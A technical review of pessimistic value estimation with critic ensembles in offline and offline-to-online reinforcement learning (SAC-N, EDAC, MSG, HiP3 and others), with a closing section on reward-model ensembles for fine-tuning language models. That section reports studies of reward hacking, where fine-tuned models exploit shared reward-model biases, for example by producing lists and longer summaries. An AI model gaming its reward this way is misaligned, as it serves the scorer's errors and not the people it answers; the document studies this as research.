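The case for clipping is strongest when the critic is a small, plain network with no other safeguard. In the 2018 tests of TD3, the return in Ant fell by 80% without the minimum. Part of BRO's advantage comes from combining its components. The best version of standard SAC with BRO's critic network reached only about 25% of the maximum score, compared with over 90% for BRO.

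Practice in 2026 is still divided. That year's algorithms from Soffair and Katz and from Gao and colleagues keep the minimum of several critics and add further penalties to it. Other work from 2026 does not set the level of pessimism until the agent starts to interact with its environment.

### From offline training to online improvement

In *offline-to-online* learning, an agent first trains on a fixed dataset and then improves through limited real interaction. Pessimism protects the agent in the first stage, when it can't test its estimates, but the resulting policy may explore too little in the second.

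*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best starting policy depends on whether the online task matches the offline data. The researchers trained a dynamics model on offline data and used it to produce policies with different priorities. The most optimistic policy maximized the reward the model predicted, and the most pessimistic minimized the model's uncertainty. The pessimistic policy earned the most reward when the online task was the same as in the data, but the optimistic policy earned the most when the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality.

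Their algorithm, HiP3, therefore postpones the choice. During offline training, it builds a pool of policies that balance predicted reward against uncertainty in different ways. It then tries them briefly on the online task and keeps the best few. At every online step, a bandit algorithm uses the current state and past rewards to pick one of these policies, which acts and receives further training. The agent can therefore be more cautious in some states than in others.

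The table shows average scores over 12 D4RL datasets after 100,000 online steps. Cal-QL, AWAC and PEX are earlier offline-to-online methods. MBPO is a model-based algorithm that started without any offline data.

| Algorithm | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| PEX | 54.4 | 40.3 |

On average, the three earlier methods did worse than an agent that had never seen the offline data. Pessimism may be part of the reason, but MBPO also learns a dynamics model and the other three don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pessimism from that of the model. An agent also gains less from exploring when the data already contain good behaviour to copy. On the three datasets that include expert behaviour, Cal-QL averaged 105 on the unchanged tasks, ahead of HiP3 with 93 and MBPO with 72.

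Replacing the pool with a single policy lowered HiP3's average score in all 12 changed-task settings. The policy that the bandit chose most often accounted for only 42% of the steps on average, so the bandit did not settle on one policy. HiP3's trial runs give it some extra experience of the online task before the 100,000 steps begin, but this explains little of its lead. Ranking the policies without trial runs lowered the average on four changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4. As with earlier methods, HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training before it improves.

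## Many critics trained on a fixed dataset

An offline agent collects no data during training, so pessimism can't harm its exploration, and a strong penalty is easier to justify than it is online. Earlier offline methods often took the minimum of two critics, but only alongside some other safeguard. An and colleagues removed the other safeguards to test how well the minimum worked alone.

### SAC-N

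Their algorithm, SAC-N, is ordinary SAC with N critics instead of two. It trains all of them towards the shared Bellman target described earlier, which uses their lowest estimate for the policy's action in the next state. The policy update also uses the minimum, so the policy shifts towards actions whose lowest estimate across the N critics is higher.

SAC-N does not measure how far an action is from the data. If the policy stays near the data, it is because the shared targets pull the critics' values together on logged actions but leave them free to differ on other actions. Suppose a warehouse robot's logs contain many trips that steer at 0.3 at some junction. The critics may still give nearly identical values at 0.35, in which case the policy can move there.

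### Results on D4RL in 2021

An and colleagues tested SAC-N on three simulated locomotion tasks with six D4RL datasets each. The datasets range from random actions to expert behaviour, and the "medium" ones come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. The table shows average scores over four runs.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Walker2d, medium | Average of all 18 |
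|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 43.2 | 54.1 | 70.9 | 49.9 |
| SAC with two critics | 55.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 16.2 |
| REM | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| CQL, as reproduced | 46.9 | 61.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 67.5 | 100.3 | 87.9 | 84.5 |

On the medium hopper data, SAC-N matched an expert although the dataset contains no expert behaviour. REM, an earlier method, also trains an ensemble of critics but uses randomly weighted averages of their values. It still failed when An and colleagues tried it with up to 1,000 critics, so SAC-N's gain came from taking the minimum, not from having many networks. Plain SAC did slightly better than SAC-N on one HalfCheetah dataset, 86.8 against 84.5. That dataset records an expert's whole training history, so it covers a wide range of actions and makes pessimism less necessary.

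CQL, the previous leader, lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, however reliable those estimates are. To see whether SAC-N was less restrictive, An and colleagues sampled 500,000 logged actions from each medium dataset and measured the distance from each to the action the trained policy chose in the same state. SAC-N's choices ranged farther from the data than CQL's. Since SAC-N also scored higher on those datasets, many of its departures from the logged actions must have been improvements that CQL's penalty discouraged.

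A second experiment fits this explanation. Giving CQL more critics did not help much, and its score on the medium hopper data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100. CQL already applies a blanket penalty, so the larger ensemble seems to have made it more pessimistic than necessary.

### Why some tasks needed 500 critics

SAC-N used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and 20 on most Walker2d datasets, but 200 to 500 on Hopper. The critics run in parallel on a graphics card, so using 500 only doubled the time per training step compared with SAC. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes.

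By the c(N) formula, going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty for a given spread. If hopper needed 500 critics, their spread must have been too small somewhere, and An and colleagues traced this to the critics' *gradients*. A critic's gradient at an action points in the direction that increases the critic's value estimate fastest.

Take a logged action a on which all the critics agree, and let qⱼ be critic j's gradient there, scaled to length 1. For a short step of size k in direction w,

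Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k(w · qⱼ)

The first term is the same for every critic, so any disagreement comes from the second:

Var[Qⱼ(s, a + kw)] ≈ k² · Var(w · qⱼ) = k² · wᵀVw

Here V is the covariance matrix of the gradients, which describes how they vary from critic to critic. Adding up its variance over all the perpendicular directions gives

total variance = 1 − |q̄|²

where q̄ is the average gradient. If every gradient points the same way, q̄ has length 1 and the variance is zero in every direction. The critics then agree about nearby actions that none of them has any data on.

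Suppose the robot controls its speed and steering, and four critics all value a logged move at 10. In the aligned case, two critics' gradients point 10 degrees left of "faster" and the other two point 10 degrees right of it. In the spread case, the four gradients point towards faster, slower, left and right. The table shows the minimum of the four values after a step of 0.5.

| Change to the logged move | Minimum, aligned gradients | Minimum, spread gradients |
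|---|---|---|
| Faster | 10.49 | 9.50 |
| Slower | 9.51 | 9.50 |
| Left or right | 9.91 | 9.50 |
| Faster and left equally | 10.29 | 9.65 |

When the gradients are aligned, all four critics assign the faster move a value of 10.49. The minimum then equals the average, so there is no penalty, and the actor speeds up even if no logged trip was that fast. When the gradients are spread, every departure from the logged move lowers the minimum.

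An and colleagues proved a general version. If the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε (where 1 means the same direction), then in some direction the variance is at most

k² · (ε/d) · (N − 1)/N

where d is the number of controls. On the medium hopper data, ensembles with more closely aligned gradients also produced worse policies. A very large ensemble is more likely to include a critic whose gradient points elsewhere, but this is an expensive way to get one.

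### EDAC: spreading the gradients

Their second algorithm, EDAC (short for *ensemble-diversified actor-critic*), spreads the gradients directly. It adds this term to the critics' training loss, computed at logged actions:

η/(N − 1) · (sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs of gradients)

The term weighted by η pushes the gradients apart, which shortens q̄ and so raises the total variance. Ideally the term would raise the variance in the least penalized direction, but that is slow to compute. If the gradients end up evenly spread, the two goals coincide, and the variance is k²/d in every direction.

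The term acts on the critics' slopes and does not change their values at logged actions. An and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding the critics for disagreeing about the values of logged actions. On expert Walker2d data, the best of three settings reached a return of 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. Disagreement protects the agent only if it is much larger away from the data than on it. With the strongest setting, the standard deviation across critics was 10.6 on logged actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC.

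EDAC used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 on Hopper, and averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets, about the same as SAC-N. The next table shows the effect of the diversity term on Hopper with the ensemble fixed at 50 critics.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
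| Random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Without the diversity term, 50 critics were useless on the medium and expert data, which come from a single policy and contain little variety. On the random data, the term only hurt performance, probably because critics' gradients can also align when they have all learned the same correct slope from the data. If the logs contain trips at many speeds and the faster ones earned more, the critics should all assign higher values to faster speeds. The diversity term pushes their gradients apart anyway, because it penalizes agreement whether it is well supported by the data or accidental.

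### Failures on the robot hand

The Adroit tasks in D4RL require a simulated hand with 24 joints to turn a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. The "human" datasets contain 25 human demonstrations per task, or only 5,000 transitions for the pen task. The "cloned" datasets mix the demonstrations with data from a policy trained to copy them.

| Dataset | Copying the data | CQL, as reproduced | SAC-N | EDAC |
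|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 25.8 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| Pen, cloned | 38.3 | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Door, human | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 10.7 |
| Hammer, human | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Relocate, human | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An and colleagues suspect that SAC-N failed on the human pen data because the dataset is small. EDAC never used an η above 5 on the locomotion tasks, but it needed η = 1,000 to succeed on the human pen data. The researchers also stopped training after 200,000 steps because CQL's performance on these tasks degraded with longer training. Hardly any method learned the hammer and relocation tasks, so those scores provide little evidence about the minimum rule.

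EDAC's success on the pen task did not replicate well. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, reran ten offline algorithms in a single codebase and reported the final policy's score. EDAC's score on the human pen data fell to 5.1, while copying the data scored 71.0. The results on the expert datasets are more damaging, because the agent only needs to imitate those data. Copying scored over 100 on all four expert hand tasks. SAC-N scored 87 on the pen, 25 on the hammer and about zero on the other two. EDAC matched copying on the door but scored −1.6 on the pen.

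A method that constrains the policy to the logged actions can always fall back on imitating them. SAC-N and EDAC have no such constraint, so they stay near good demonstrations only if the critics' disagreement keeps them there. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the critics disagreed too little and let the policy move away from the demonstrations, or became so pessimistic that the policy could not learn which actions were better.

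In the same rerun, EDAC had the highest average of the ten algorithms on nine locomotion datasets (92.9), and SAC-N had the highest on Maze2d, a set of simple navigation tasks. Both scored 0 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze. SAC-N scored only 40.8 on the medium hopper data, where An and colleagues had reported 100.3. That dataset accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two sets of SAC-N results.

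### Larger batches instead of more critics

Nikulin and colleagues trained SAC-N with far fewer critics and no diversity term. Their version, LB-SAC, uses 10,000 transitions per training step instead of 256 and multiplies the learning rate by √(10,000/256), or about 6. It needs 2 to 8 critics on HalfCheetah, 4 to 30 on Walker2d and 20 to 50 on Hopper.

| Algorithm | Average score, 18 datasets | Average time to converge | Most critics used |
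|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 167 minutes | 500 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 184 minutes | 50 |
| LB-SAC | 86.4 | 50 minutes | 50 |

EDAC used smaller ensembles but saved no time overall because it needed more training steps. LB-SAC mainly improves training speed, because larger batches make the critics disagree about unfamiliar actions sooner. Raising the learning rate without enlarging the batch didn't work, and batches above 10,000 brought diminishing returns.

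The critics' disagreement builds up during training, so the length of training also affects how pessimistic the agent becomes. Nikulin and colleagues could see when a policy had converged because they tested it repeatedly in the simulator, which a developer with only a dataset can't do.

Large batches also caused problems on the medium hopper data, where LB-SAC worked with 25 critics only after the researchers added layer normalization. This strengthened the penalty on unfamiliar actions. On the medium HalfCheetah data, where the penalty was already strong enough, the same change lowered the score by almost 10 points.

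### How the methods stand now

The 2021 scores depended on choosing N and η separately for each dataset, and researchers made such choices by testing policies in the simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that this hidden online tuning makes published scores hard to compare. The problem is particularly direct for SAC-N because N sets the amount of pessimism. Tuning N in the simulator means using the real environment to decide how far to trust the critics, when an offline agent is supposed to decide this from its data.

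Their protocol accounts for the test episodes that tuning requires. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then simulate a developer who has eight of these policies and can run only a limited number of test episodes before picking one. No algorithm was consistently best across nine varied datasets. The strongest were ReBRAC, which came first on five datasets for at least some number of test episodes, and IQL, which did so on four. Neither relies on a large ensemble. ReBRAC combines the minimum of two critics with a penalty for departing from logged actions, and IQL avoids evaluating unlogged actions.

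Jackson and colleagues also reimplemented the algorithms and ran each five times on 15 locomotion datasets. The last column below averages their scores.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, expert | Hopper, expert | Walker2d, expert | Hopper, medium | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 93.0 | 109.5 | 108.5 | 55.7 | 52.5 |
| SAC-N | 98.8 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 75.2 | 69.9 |
| EDAC | 2.3 | 4.9 | 79.0 | 100.8 | 61.7 |
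| IQL | 96.3 | 105.5 | 112.7 | 64.7 | 69.9 |
| ReBRAC | 106.3 | 108.2 | 112.4 | 101.8 | 77.4 |

On the same 15 datasets, the original results average 82.5 for SAC-N and 82.9 for EDAC. Much of the difference comes from collapses on expert data, where simple copying does very well. Poor tuning may have caused these collapses. An and colleagues used 100 critics on the expert Walker2d data, and Nikulin and colleagues slowed the target networks tenfold on that dataset alone. But a method that fails completely when its settings are slightly off is a poor choice for an agent that can't be tested first. SAC-N and EDAC can produce excellent policies for simulated locomotion, and researchers still use them. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) applies SAC-N to controlling fluid flows from recorded data.

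Some newer work keeps the ensemble but replaces the minimum. Suppose a policy takes the left and right aisles equally often at a junction. One critic values them at 12 and 8, the other at 8 and 12. Both critics therefore value the junction at 10, but SAC-N takes the lowest value for each aisle separately and values the junction at 8. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that SAC-N in effect plans for the worst point in a box that contains every such combination of the critics' values for different actions. They tested two tighter sets. The *convex hull* contains only weighted averages of the critics and gives 10 in this example. An *ellipsoid* covers 90% of the critics' estimates and accounts for how the values of different actions vary together.

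| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 samples per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 samples per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The policies that collected the data scored 89 at landing the simulated spacecraft. With little data, SAC-N scored lower than they did and the ellipsoid scored higher. The ellipsoid's advantage shrank as the data grew. On CartPole, a balancing task, it led SAC-N by only 3 points with 1,000 transitions, and all three methods scored 100 with 100,000. The approach needs a value for every available action, so it applies to tasks with a short list of actions but not to continuous controls like those of the locomotion robots.

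Upadhyay's UNIQ, which builds on IQL, instead adjusts its caution from state to state. It measures how badly its value estimates violate the Bellman equation on a held-out fifth of the dataset, then divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high percentile of these errors, which makes disagreement roughly comparable across tasks. Where the result is large, the agent values the state more cautiously. In a single run on the hopper replay data, removing this calibration cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1, and increasing the ensemble from three members to five cut it to 16.8.

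UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, and used an estimated tenth of EDAC's memory. The comparison appears to use UNIQ's best scores during training but the other methods' final scores, so UNIQ's lead over IQL may be smaller than it looks. Upadhyay uses held-out data instead of the simulator to select the penalty for each task.

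## Errors that every ensemble member shares

The minimum rule corrects an overestimate only if at least one ensemble member doesn't share it. When four critics valued the warehouse ramp at 14, 9, 6 and 3, the minimum of 3 kept the robot away. If they had valued it at 14, 13, 14.5 and 13.5, the minimum would have been 13, and the robot would have driven up to the locked gate. Networks with the same design and training data can easily make the same errors, because they tend to fill gaps in the data in the same way.

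### How correlation weakens the minimum

Suppose member i's estimate of an action with true value q is

Qᵢ = q + σ(√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ)

S is an error that all members share and Eᵢ is an error of member i alone. Both are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it passes into the minimum untouched. Only the individual errors pull the minimum down on average:

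E[min(Q₁, …, Q_N)] = q − c(N) · σ · √(1 − ρ)

With ten members and ρ = 0.8, taking the minimum lowers the estimate by about 0.69σ on average (1.54 × 0.45σ), compared with 1.54σ if the errors were independent. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.89σ, so it is often larger than this reduction. All ten members overestimate 23% of the time, compared with 0.1% for independent errors. Adding members is a poor remedy because it would take about 2,000 of them to restore the reduction to 1.54σ.

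The next table shows how often the robot from the earlier example, whose usual route is worth 5, switches to an unfamiliar route when σ is 2.

| Rule | Takes the bad route (worth 3) | Takes the good route (worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Minimum of ten, independent errors | 0.00000001 | 0.025 |
| Minimum of ten, ρ = 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.42 |
| Mean of ten, ρ = 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

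When ensemble members' errors are correlated, the minimum is less likely to block bad routes, but also less likely to block good ones. It still blocks the bad route much more often than the mean does. The minimum subtracts a margin that sometimes happens to be large enough to cover the shared error, but it doesn't correct that error.

The estimates alone don't show how large the shared error is. If each member's error has standard deviation σ = 2 and the errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.8, the members scatter around their common centre with a standard deviation of 0.89. An ensemble with independent errors and σ = 0.89 would look the same, but the average of ten members would typically be off by 1.8 in the correlated ensemble and by 0.3 in the independent one. Disagreement is a useful warning only if shared errors tend to be large where members also disagree.

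### How a common Bellman target couples the critics

Some of the correlation comes from the training method. In SAC-N and many other algorithms, every critic learns from the same Bellman target. Suppose a corridor leads to the ramp and the policy would take the ramp, which the four critics value at 14, 9, 6 and 3. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the corridor move, the shared minimum target is 2.7. After training, all four critics value the corridor move at about 2.7 because they share that target, even though none of them was trained on data about the ramp.

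With *independent targets*, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next state:

yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

The four critics then value the corridor move at 12.6, 8.1, 5.4 and 2.7, so their disagreement about the ramp carries over to the step before it. The agent can then apply pessimism when it updates the policy. Independent targets don't remove errors that come from the data or the network design. If all four critics value the ramp at 13 or more, all four will also overvalue the corridor.

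Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets can also turn pessimism into optimism. Taking a minimum at every step is at least as pessimistic as taking one for the whole plan if lowering one value never raises another, but with neural networks it can. This can happen even with a straight line fitted to the values at speeds 1 and 2. Its prediction for speed 3 is twice the value at speed 2 minus the value at speed 1, so lowering the value at speed 1 raises the prediction.

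### The theorem

The theorem compares the lower confidence bounds that the two kinds of target produce for the policy's next actions. It uses four quantities:

- **R** is the list of logged rewards.
- **C** is a table of weights. A trained network's value for each next action is a weighted sum of its training targets (plus a remainder from its random starting weights), and C contains those weights. Some can be negative.
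- **B** = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ carries values back through t further rounds of training.
- **D** is the remainder, the part of a critic's random starting values that the data don't correct. It differs from critic to critic.

Leaving out a term that vanishes as training continues, the lower bounds are

Independent targets: BCR − √E[(BD)²]

Shared targets: BCR − B√E[D²]

The expectations are over ensemble members, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. BCR is the ensemble's average value without any pessimism. With independent targets, the algorithm propagates the errors through B and then measures their spread with a square root. The square root can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate. With shared targets, the algorithm measures the spread first and then propagates it through B. If B has negative entries, the propagated penalty can be negative,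 in which case subtracting it adds a bonus.

For example, take two logged transitions, A and B, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of one standard deviation. The critics' values for the policy's next action after A have a standard deviation of 3, so pessimism lowers a shared target for A by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Suppose the network extrapolates so that lowering A's target by 1 raises its value for the next action after B by 1. That value then rises by 2.7. If the critics' own disagreement there has a standard deviation of 1, subtracting it still leaves the value 1.7 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, the disagreement after A carries over, so the standard deviation after B becomes √(2.7² + 1²), or about 2.9, and the lower bound is that far below the average.

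The proof makes the strong assumptions that the networks are infinitely wide, differ only in their starting weights, and fit their targets exactly in each round. It also assumes that the policy is fixed and deterministic, that there are no terminal states, and that γC is small enough for the values to converge. The proof uses the mean minus one standard deviation rather than the minimum, but the mechanism also applies to the minimum. In the example above, the minimum of ten independent estimates would produce an average bonus of 1.7 × 1.54, or about 2.6.

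### Simulations of the problem

To check that the bonus could occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear critics, for which the same formulas hold. After excluding unstable cases, they found a bonus for at least one next action in 221 runs. Extrapolation was likely because each run had only 25 transitions and each critic had 60 inputs. The result shows that the problem isn't confined to infinitely wide networks, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

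Shared targets did better in a second simulation, where an agent moved along a line and all data from the middle third was deleted. The evaluated policy always moves right, so it has to cross the gap from states on the left but not from states on the right. A good ensemble's estimates should therefore disagree on the left and agree on the right. Independent targets produced this pattern, and shared targets also gave a seemingly reasonable lower bound, whether they were computed as the minimum or as the mean minus two standard deviations.

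On the same task, the useful pattern of disagreement collapsed as the networks grew wider under the theorem's scaling of the weights. It survived under a different scaling that lets very wide networks keep learning new features. The theorem's formulas therefore describe a simplified kind of network whose uncertainty estimates are worse than those of the networks people use.

### MSG and its results

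Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) trains each critic on its own target and applies pessimism only in the policy update, where the policy maximizes the mean of the critics minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. With four critics, this bound is always below their minimum, so the policy update is no less pessimistic than it would be if it used the minimum.

MSG can also add a penalty like CQL's to each critic's loss, with weight α:

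α · (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the logged actions)

Ghasemipour and colleagues found this necessary when the data contained only expert behaviour, and helpful when small deviations could have large consequences, as in Hopper and Walker2d. If the data contain no examples of bad actions, an ensemble can't learn that those actions are bad, and its members may all make the same error in estimating their value.

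The clearest gains came on AntMaze. The logs contain runs between arbitrary points in a maze, so the agent has to combine parts of different runs to get from one corner to the opposite one, and it is rewarded only at the goal. The table compares MSG's average scores with the published results for CQL and IQL.

| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
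| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

On the large-play dataset, the best version with 64 critics had α = 0. Its only safeguard was the critics' disagreement, apart from a short initial phase of copying the data. The researchers chose each dataset's settings by test score, so a developer without a simulator might not match these results.

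Replacing the independent targets with shared ones required changing two lines of code. Both shared versions, one with the minimum and one with the lower confidence bound, failed completely on the medium and large mazes with either 4 or 64 critics. On 12 locomotion datasets, the shared minimum matched MSG with 4 critics, but with 64 it did significantly worse on 7 of them. MSG's scores on the 12 datasets hardly changed with ensemble size.

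These results show that the choice of target matters, but scores alone can't establish why. The cause could be a hidden bonus, or it could be over-pessimism. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is discounted to about 5% of its size, while the penalties at each step keep adding up. Shared targets could therefore let the penalties outweigh a distant reward without producing any bonus.

Pessimism can also enter both the critics' targets and the actor's objective, in different forms. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes PBRL, an algorithm whose critics learn from targets with separately tuned penalties for familiar and unfamiliar actions. Its actor uses the minimum over critics. Replacing that minimum with the mean still gave reasonable scores, because the critics were already pessimistic, but the minimum worked best.

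### Why large shared ensembles sometimes succeed

SAC-N seems to contradict these findings, since it used a shared minimum and achieved excellent locomotion scores with as many as 500 critics. Ensemble size probably explains part of the difference in results. An and colleagues chose the size for each dataset and needed only 10 critics on HalfCheetah, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues used 64 on every dataset. By the c(N) formula, 64 critics subtract about 50% more than 10 do, and with shared targets this gap builds up over many steps.

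The algorithms also differed in that Ghasemipour and colleagues began training by imitating the data and tuned the CQL-style penalty for the shared minimum as well. Such a penalty may work badly with a large shared ensemble, as it did when An and colleagues added critics to CQL.

There is no conflict on AntMaze, where SAC-N and EDAC both scored 0 when Tarasov and colleagues tested them. Locomotion data may be easier for shared targets because the policy's next action often resembles logged actions. The network can then interpolate between nearby targets instead of extrapolating, and negative weights should matter less. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has confirmed it by measuring the weights on the benchmark tasks.

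### Cheap ensembles

Training 64 separate critics slowed MSG to about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs whose members share most of their weights:

- **Multi-head ensembles** have one common network with a separate final layer for each member. With 64 members, they ran at 88% of single-critic speed.
- **Multi-input multi-output ensembles** feed several copies of the input into one network, which returns one estimate per member. They ran at 61%.
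- **Batch ensembles** share each layer's main weights but rescale its inputs and outputs differently for each member. They ran at 29%.

Batch ensembles did well on the locomotion tasks. On AntMaze, all three designs failed with most settings, although they used independent targets.

Shared layers are a likely cause. In a multi-head ensemble, the common network turns a state and action into a list of features z, and member i's value is a weighted sum, wᵢ · z. If the common network gives the ramp nearly the same features as an ordinary aisle, every member will give the ramp nearly the same value as that aisle, however much the members' final weights differ. Separate networks might represent the ramp differently. Ghasemipour and colleagues didn't measure how correlated the members' errors were, so this explanation is untested. EDAC's diversity term addresses a related lack of variety by spreading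 the critics' gradients, but the critics still share targets.

### Reward models that agree on bad answers

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune language models using a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole answer is the action. Fine-tuning for higher scores also favours answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as *reward hacking* or *over-optimization*. Because the reward models in an ensemble score complete answers here, no Bellman target couples them, but they can still share errors through their training data and common starting model.

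Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported an early, encouraging result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the five scores by taking the minimum, the mean, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

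The first experiments used the scores for *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% without noise.

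Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it without a further penalty for moving away from the original model. A small penalty of 0.01 was enough to stop it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. The variance penalty also kept the policy where the reward models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between them rose by about 20% during training, compared with 150% when the policy maximized the mean.

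This design left out systematic label bias, an important source of shared error. Because the large reward model both produced the labels and defined the truth, the only label errors were random flips. Human labels can be biased in ways that every reward model learns, for example if people slightly prefer longer answers.

### Helping or herding

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

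The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data but disagreed about new answers. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarization task, answers chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

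Eisenstein and colleagues mainly studied the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. They also tried the minimum and found it worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on the summarization task. The minimum is a problem here because preference data determine only the differences between scores. One model might score two answers 1 and 3, while an equally good model scores them 101 and 103. The minimum would then always come from the first model. They avoided this by training the scores of each pair to add up to about zero.

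Their ensembles still rewarded bad habits. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after fine-tuning with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. They ran these tests with the mean of the members' rewards. The minimum might have reduced the lists, because only three of the five members produced that many when used alone. It probably couldn't have prevented the changes in summary length, which occurred with every member.

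Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Fine-tuning moves the policy far from that data, where every reward model can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A critic ensemble with closely aligned gradients fails in a similar way.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a reward-model ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share one network and have separate linear outputs. It relies on different starting weights and training procedures to make the outputs diverse. Since every output depends on the same features, the evidence from pretraining seeds and from AntMaze gives some reason to doubt that the outputs will be diverse enough.

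### What a larger ensemble can't remove

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, made the argument about shared errors precise for the mean. They consider an ideally fine-tuned policy that balances reward r against a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) · exp(r/λ)

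If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, that answer gets exp(1/λ) times the weight it should have, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This factor is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1, so the same error does far more damage when the penalty is weaker.

As an ensemble grows, the true reward of the policy trained on its mean provably approaches that of a policy trained on the members' expected score. The difference shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of members. Training approaches the best possible policy if the members are right on average, but if they share a bias, it converges to the policy that exploits that bias.

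The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, but the formula for the ideal policy shows what the minimum would change. Suppose all five members overrate a bad answer by 1, and their independent errors have a standard deviation that is 0.1 higher for this answer than for ordinary ones. The minimum lowers its score relative to the others by 1.16 × 0.1, or about 0.12. With λ = 0.5, the factor by which the policy overweights the answer falls only from 7.4 to about 5.9. If the members disagreed equally about every answer, the minimum would lower all scores by the same amount on average and leave that factor at 7.4.

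### A minimum over language models

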